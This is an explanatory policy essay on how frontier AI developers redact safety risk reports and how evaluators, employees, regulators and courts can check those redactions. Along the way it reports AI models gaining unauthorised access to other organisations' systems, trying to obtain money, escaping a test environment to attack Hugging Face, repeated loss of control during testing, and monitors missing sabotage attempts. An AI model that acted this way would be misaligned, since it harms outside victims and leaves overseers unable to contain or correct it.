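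This system works best against a clear breach, such as a redaction that Anthropic didn't disclose. It works less well against an unnecessary redaction, because the company only aims to minimise redactions, so an employee who thinks a passage should have been public may have only a difference of opinion to report. An employee who takes the matter outside the company can presumably criticise the redaction but not reveal the text, which makes the criticism hard for others to assess.

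It is also unclear how many of the 200 employees will check the redactions. Anthropic doesn't say how it chooses them, and few may have time to compare two versions of such a long report. Many probably own shares in the company, which would disqualify an outside reviewer. When METR examined the staff survey, it worried that employees might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in follow-up conversations. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

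A dispute at OpenAI illustrates what employees may risk. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

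The three researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information. Evaluators share that interest, because a company that can't rely on its staff to follow the rules will probably show outsiders less. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since somebody can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator an accurate picture. Whoever is right, an employee at any developer who notices a misleading redaction now has a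 reason to hesitate before telling a reviewer.

Clearer rules would help both the developer and the evaluator. Before a review starts, they could agree which employees may speak to the evaluator, on which subjects and through which channels. The developer could also promise not to punish anyone who keeps to those terms. METR's private interviews for the pilot report were a small step in this direction, though an evaluator can't test much in a single interview.

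### What reviewers are free to publish

Reviewers sign confidentiality agreements too, and some of these agreements let the developer change or block the review. For the pilot, Anthropic checked METR's text before publication but made no changes. METR's informal understanding was that Anthropic was checking for leaks of confidential information, not approving METR's conclusions.

The terms in March and May 2026 were stricter in one respect, since Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none appeared. In March, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR told readers about the change and said the missing information was not important to any of its major conclusions. METR made no redactions in May.

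OpenAI had similar power over METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, which carried a note that the company's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. Readers can allow for redactions more easily than for this kind of approval, because they can see where a company has blacked out text but not where wording was softened at its request.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy bars reviewers only from disclosing confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They may publish anything else, including complaints about how the company treated them. The policy therefore gives Anthropic no general veto, but Jurkovic and colleagues accepted one when they reviewed part of the August report, presumably because that review was voluntary and fell outside the formal procedure. METR says it wants to move towards agreements that let a company redact a review but not veto it.

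METR also depends on Anthropic for the access it needs to do its work, and Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest don't address this. A developer that dislikes a review can offer less access next time. So far, there is little sign that this has made METR timid, although the public can't see what an evaluator decided not to ask for. METR published its view that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate and that the company had miscounted a survey answer, and Anthropic gave it extensive access again later in the year.

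A reviewer can at least tell readers how far redactions affected its own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. At the start of the report, METR states that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. This statement covers the case that Anthropic's materiality question misses, because it applies whether or not the reviewer agrees with a company.

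### Proposals to publish the findings

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that it found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator, led the company to discover a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

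In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings on the incidents in full. They pointed out that OpenAI had published its full technical report on its own incident on 26 August. They also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, a question Anthropic had not addressed.

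A promise of full publication, made before anyone knows the findings, would stop a developer from publishing only the reviews it likes. But the developer may then show reviewers only what it is willing to make public. Anthropic can give reviewers its training details because they have agreed not to publish them. A promise to publish every conclusion that still let the company redact confidential facts would avoid most of this problem.

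METR's terms for its November 2026 assessment came close to this, because they let METR tell readers about any redactions and how important they were. A deadline would strengthen such terms, because a company that can't veto a review may still be able to delay it until the model is out of date.

Anthropic's policy provides for another kind of audit, whose results would be much easier to publish. About once a year, Anthropic will commission an outside organisation to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. It doesn't say whether the public will see the findings. An auditor with both versions of each risk report could count the redactions, check that Anthropic disclosed every one and confirm that at least 200 employees received the full text. Publishing those results would not reveal any of the removed text.

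## Checking by regulators, legislators and courts

An outside evaluator reads only what a developer agrees to show it. A government can demand documents, but it can reliably check redactions only if an official can see the full text, is required to read it, and can get wrongly withheld passages published. No public body currently meets all three conditions for AI risk documents.

| Body | Can it see the full text? | Must it look? | Can it get the text published? |
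|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | With a subpoena or a lawsuit | No | Only through a court |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No, it receives summaries | Only at incident reports | No |
| New York's AI office, from January 2027 | Not unless it makes a rule requiring full frameworks | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Nearly all of it | It has no duty to compare versions | It has no clear power to |
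| Committees of the US Congress | With a subpoena | No | Yes |
| Courts | If it becomes evidence in a case | Only at what the parties dispute | Yes, by refusing to seal it |

### California's enforcement powers

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, which lists four violations: failing to publish or send a "compliant document", making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own safety framework. Improper redaction is not on the list, so the Attorney General would have to argue that a document with an unnecessary or unexplained redaction isn't compliant, which seems a fair reading.

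The penalties apply only to large developers. A developer with yearly revenue below $500 million must still follow the redaction rules when it publishes a transparency report, but the act sets no penalty if it doesn't.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements is of limited use against bad redactions. It covers all frontier developers' statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and large developers' statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Suppose a company says it removed a figure as a trade secret when it really wanted to avoid embarrassment. That is a false statement about the company's motive, but arguably not about catastrophic risk. The ban applies more clearly if the company also falsely says that the missing figure doesn't affect its risk rating.

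Even then, the company has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely but carelessly believed that a figure was immaterial would fail the second condition. A company that recorded its reasons at the time would find the defence easier to prove, so honest developers have an incentive to write a full internal explanation for each redaction.

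Nobody in California routinely reviews redactions. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it, but the act doesn't require it to review their summaries about internal use, and the office never receives the unredacted versions of public documents. The Attorney General has no inspection schedule. In the earlier example, a developer cited public safety to redact how long testers took to beat a bioweapons filter, which was nine hours. The state would probably learn that this reason was weak only if someone inside the company reported it.

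SB 53 bars a company from retaliating against an employee who tells the Attorney General about a suspected violation, if the employee's job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, who do some of the testing that risk reports describe, but the final law does not.

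The public would not see the employee's report, because the act exempts employees' reports, incident reports and assessments of internal use from the California Public Records Act. The Attorney General may pass employees' reports and incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after considering any risk to trade secrets or security. From 2027, the Attorney General must also publish a yearly summary of employees' reports that omits names and anything that would compromise a trade secret.

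### The audits that California dropped

In July 2025, an earlier version of SB 53 proposed yearly audits by outside organisations to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators had dropped the audits by September in response to opponents' concerns. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal use confidential. The July version would have required developers to publish those assessments and explain any redactions.

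California returned to auditing a year later, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

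These laws mainly determine who may call themselves an auditor and how independent they must be. Illinois goes further. A law signed there in July 2026 requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California, Connecticut and Virginia all have state-recognised verification schemes, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An auditor checking whether a company follows its own framework would have an opportunity to compare the public and full versions of its documents, but whether the auditor does so will depend on what the audit has to cover.

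### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the act taking effect. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, so the group could not sue under the act.

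A more serious case came in July, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although another category covers models that deceive their developers in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", so it might have covered this attack.

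OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI wanted a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and that it refused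 to give details of every incident it knew about.

If the allegation is right, an official may not see the full text even with a subpoena, because the recipient can redact its answer and the state then has to ask a judge to order more. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

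The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over conduct that other laws forbid, so SB 53 could still matter in the case. But the dispute is about how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public and investigators. No court appears to have ruled on whether a redaction under SB 53 was necessary.

The lawsuit is still at an early stage, but the complaint already publicly discloses new information: OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. A trial could reveal more. Companies usually hand over sensitive documents in litigation under an order that keeps them confidential. However, once a party files a document in a California court as a basis for a ruling, the judge can generally seal it only for an overriding interest, and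 must seal as little as possible. This standard is close to SB 53's test of necessity, but a judge applies it instead of the developer.

A lawsuit is a slow way to obtain a missing paragraph, and most missing paragraphs will never lead to one. Bonta's office is at least building up its capacity by creating an AI accountability programme, The American Bazaar reports. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reports that Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

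### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will rely on much the same enforcement as California's law when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's disaster agency, the new office in the Department of Financial Services will specialise in these developers, but it has no duty to check redactions. If the office used its rulemaking power to collect full frameworks and then checked a few redactions in each, New York would have the first routine review of these redactions in the United States.

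The EU AI Office is in a much stronger position because it receives nearly complete Model Reports under the Code of Practice. The AI Act also lets the European Commission request further documents and evaluate models itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

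These powers help the office learn about a model's risks, but they don't help it correct what the public reads. The Code does not require the office to compare a company's public summary with the full report. Companies commit to publishing a summary only under the Code, which is voluntary, and the act does not require one. The office could still object privately to a misleading summary, and a company that depends on the office's goodwill might listen.

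Members of the public can request documents that EU institutions hold. The institutions can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing the document. A requester could argue that a severe risk creates such an interest, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules would make that argument difficult, and a Model Report would also contain details that are dangerous to publish.

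### What legislators can ask

Members of Congress can question a company about anything, including subjects that no disclosure law covers. On 10 August 2026, a group led by Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, wrote to Anthropic about the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July. Anthropic replied two weeks later. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, said that the company had not fully answered most of the questions, and complained that it had not released the logs the first letter asked for. According to the follow-up, Anthropic had not fully explained:

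- how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether Anthropic had told anyone
- which internal systems a compromised model could reach
- what the 141,006 test runs it reviewed covered, and whether they contained the only incidents
- whether anybody had warned the company, what instructions the models received and what their written reasoning showed
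- how one model tried to obtain money, and how close it came
- when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders, the people affected and the government.

Anthropic would have a good security reason not to publish the answer to the second question, since a list of reachable systems would help an intruder. It could show the list to a few officials instead. The answer to the first question is mostly a number, which would be hard to withhold for that reason. The third question proved important because Anthropic's search had missed a fourth incident, from January.

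Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour, arguing in the letter that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. Logs of a real intrusion may contain the victims' data and working methods of attack, so publishing them in full would be a poor solution. But an independent reviewer could use the logs to test the assurance, and Anthropic had already arranged for METR to investigate.

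Casar asked for full answers by 15 September, but a letter from a member of Congress is only a request, and neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's own policy requires the company to explain what it leaves out of its reply. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, and it can publish what it receives over a company's objection. This gives companies a reason to resist handing over documents, particularly if a leak would be dangerous.

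### The White House accord and the federal bills

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

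The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. This could work if the contracts let the auditors adopt the standards later. For redactions, the most important contract terms will be those that determine whether the auditor receives unredacted risk documents and may publish an objection. An auditor who reports only to management could improve a company's procedures without informing the public.

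Congress is also considering stronger measures, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The other two have particular provisions that would affect what officials could see:

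- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who works alongside the staff could notice an incident that never reached a draft report, which no comparison of two versions would reveal.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Officials could presumably delay approval until they had seen the missing evidence.

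All three bills concern what the government would learn. Once a federal agency holds a full risk report, somebody will ask for a copy. The agency will need rules for deciding which of the company's secrets to withhold, and other fields have had such rules for decades.

### Chemicals: secrecy claims that expire

The Toxic Substances Control Act regulates industrial chemicals in the United States. In the law's first 40 years, companies could mark most of what they sent to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as confidential, and these confidentiality claims lasted indefinitely unless the agency challenged them. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained something the company claimed was confidential. The EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly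 all of those.

Most of the unchallenged claims may have been sound, since the challenged ones were not a random sample. But the companies evidently made some claims they weren't prepared to defend. They risked little by doing so, because the EPA would probably never ask them to justify those claims.

Congress rewrote the procedure in 2016. It now works like this:

1. When a company submits information, it marks what it wants to keep secret and certifies that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. It must also have a reasonable basis to believe that nobody could easily discover the information by reverse engineering.
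2. The company explains the claim in writing, except for some routine categories such as customers' names and details of manufacturing processes.
3. Within 90 days, the EPA reviews most claims to hide a chemical's identity and a representative sample of at least a quarter of the other claims that need an explanation.
4. If the agency rejects a claim, it gives its reasons. The company generally has 30 days to go to court before the agency can release the information.
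5. An approved claim usually expires after ten years unless the company justifies it again.

The first claims under these rules reached the ten-year limit in June 2026. A company that withholds a chemical's name must supply a generic name that describes its structure, so readers still learn roughly what the chemical is.

A company generally can't keep health and safety studies confidential, though the EPA must still protect any part that reveals a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. This rule resembles the pesticide law at issue in Monsanto's case. The agency can also disclose protected information when necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

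The EPA left the question about reverse engineering out of the explanations it required for some older claims, and in 2019 the D.C. Circuit ruled that this omission was arbitrary. The question would suit AI well, because customers can measure a released model's abilities and many of its weaknesses by using it. A developer shouldn't be able to claim those as secrets merely because it hasn't published its own measurements.

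### Medicines: redactions that a regulator approves

The European Medicines Agency assesses medicines for sale across the European Union. Since October 2016, it has published clinical reports that companies submit when they apply for approval. These reports describe how trials worked and what happened to the patients. The agency starts from the position that most of this information is not commercially confidential.

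A company that disagrees sends the agency a copy with its proposed redactions marked, and a table that must explain how disclosing each passage would harm the company's legitimate economic interests. The agency accepts or rejects each proposal and gives a reason for any rejection, such as that the information is already public, contains nothing innovative, or is too weakly justified. The company can respond before the agency makes a final decision, and can go to court if it still objects. The company must separately anonymise information about patients.

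In the first year, the agency published about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. By its own count, 0.01% of those pages, or roughly 130, contained redactions for commercial confidentiality. This suggests that a company can disclose its safety evidence in great detail without disclosing many trade secrets. The figure doesn't measure how often the agency rejected proposed redactions, because companies may have proposed few once they knew they would have to defend each one.

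Drug companies have challenged the agency's approach in court. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the agency's decision to release most of a clinical report by PTC Therapeutics in response to a request for documents. The company argued that the whole report should be presumed confidential, but the court required the company to show how releasing specific passages would harm it.

The agency suspended most of this publication in 2018, while Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines and resumed more generally only in 2023. A system that requires officials to read every proposed redaction can stop when they have more urgent work.

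### Freedom of information: secrecy by habit

The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and other confidential commercial information that they receive from companies. Before releasing information that may qualify, an agency normally notifies the company and considers its objections. The company can sue to stop the release, and the requester can sue if the agency withholds the information.

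For 45 years, most courts asked whether disclosure would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. That changed in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the national food stamp programme. A trial judge found that releasing the figures would not cause substantial competitive harm and ordered the department to disclose them. A food retailers' trade association took over the appeal.

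The Supreme Court ruled for the retailers. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, who disagreed in part, would also have required the agency to show that disclosure would genuinely harm the owner's business.

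Under the old test, a developer that had told a federal agency that the monitor missed 6 of 50 sabotage attempts would have struggled to keep this figure secret, because no competitor could use it to build a better model. Under the new test, the developer could point out that it never publishes such figures and that the agency promised to keep them private.

Congress had separately told agencies to withhold information only if they reasonably foresee harm from disclosure, and some courts have used that requirement to bring back part of the old test. In 2022, a federal appeals court applied the requirement to a journalist's request for data from a drug trial. The court asked whether disclosure would foreseeably harm the drug company's commercial interests, and decided that it would.

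Agencies' annual reports show how often they use this exemption but not how often they reject a company's objections, so there is no standard figure to compare with those for chemicals or medicines.

### What would work for AI risk documents

Written justifications would transfer most easily. A developer could send a regulator the full explanation for each redaction on the day it publishes a report, even if the public sees only a short version. This would add little work, because SB 53 already requires the company to decide whether each redaction is necessary. It would also put the company's reasons on record before any dispute, so the company could not invent better ones later.

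Checking a sample would keep the work manageable. Suppose a report has 20 redactions, of which three are unjustified. A regulator that checks five at random, or a quarter, which is the minimum proportion for many chemical claims, has about a 60% chance of finding at least one of the three. If the company publishes four such reports a year, the chance of finding at least one unjustified redaction over the year rises to about 97%. The regulator would have to choose the sample itself and be able to recognise an unjustified redaction. It would also need a different method for omissions that the company didn't mark.

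Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has 186 pages, while the European Medicines Agency published an average of about 26,000 pages for each medicine in its first year, so length is not a good reason to avoid review. A shortage of expertise is a more serious problem, because few officials could judge whether a description of a training method would help a competitor, and those who could might earn far more at the company they were inspecting.

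The deadlines would need to be much shorter than 90 days. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so a 90-day review could finish after the next report was out. It would be better to publish the redacted report immediately than to wait for the regulator to finish reviewing it. The regulator could check material redactions first, ideally within a few weeks, because those could change a reader's view of a model already in use.

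Ten years is also far too long for most AI secrets, many of which need protection for only a few months. But automatic expiry would be dangerous for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, because the law might require their release if an employee forgot to renew the claim. Commercial claims should therefore expire unless the developer renews them, while text withheld as hazardous should stay private until a specialist has reviewed it.

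The reduced protection for health and safety studies is probably the most valuable feature to copy. A legislature could rule out trade secrecy as a reason for withholding safety test results, while still protecting the training methods behind them. Companies would argue about which tests counted, but the public could learn, for example, how often a monitor misses sabotage without anyone having to prove that competitors couldn't use that information.

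This rule can't override the misuse ground in the same way. A chemical company that loses a trade secret claim loses some money, and a court can sometimes compensate it, but if a regulator wrongly rejects a misuse claim and publishes a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, nobody can take it back. Before ordering publication, the regulator should consult specialists and ask whether more abstract wording would still convey the finding. It should also be able to order the abstract version, which would have suited the incident Anthropic removed from its August report.

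European drug regulators can make a company hand over its evidence because it can't sell a medicine without their approval. American AI regulators lack this power. If a US state demanded full risk reports without requiring approval before release, developers might write less down or keep their reports vague. Schiff's proposal for approval before release would give a federal regulator similar power, but it would also delay models that turn out to be safe.

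The Argus Leader test is a poor model for AI because it makes secrecy depend heavily on what companies usually do. If every developer hides its failed safety tests, hiding them becomes customary, which supports later claims that the tests are confidential. A law that gave a regulator access to full risk reports should therefore specify which information the public can have, and officials should avoid promising to keep the whole report confidential.

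Finally, a regulator that collected full reports from every developer would be storing their unrepaired weaknesses and trade secrets in one place, where a single break-in could expose them. The regulator could instead keep the public explanations and its own decisions, and read the most sensitive passages on the developer's premises. SB 53 already requires companies to retain the unredacted information for five years, so it would be there for an inspector to read.
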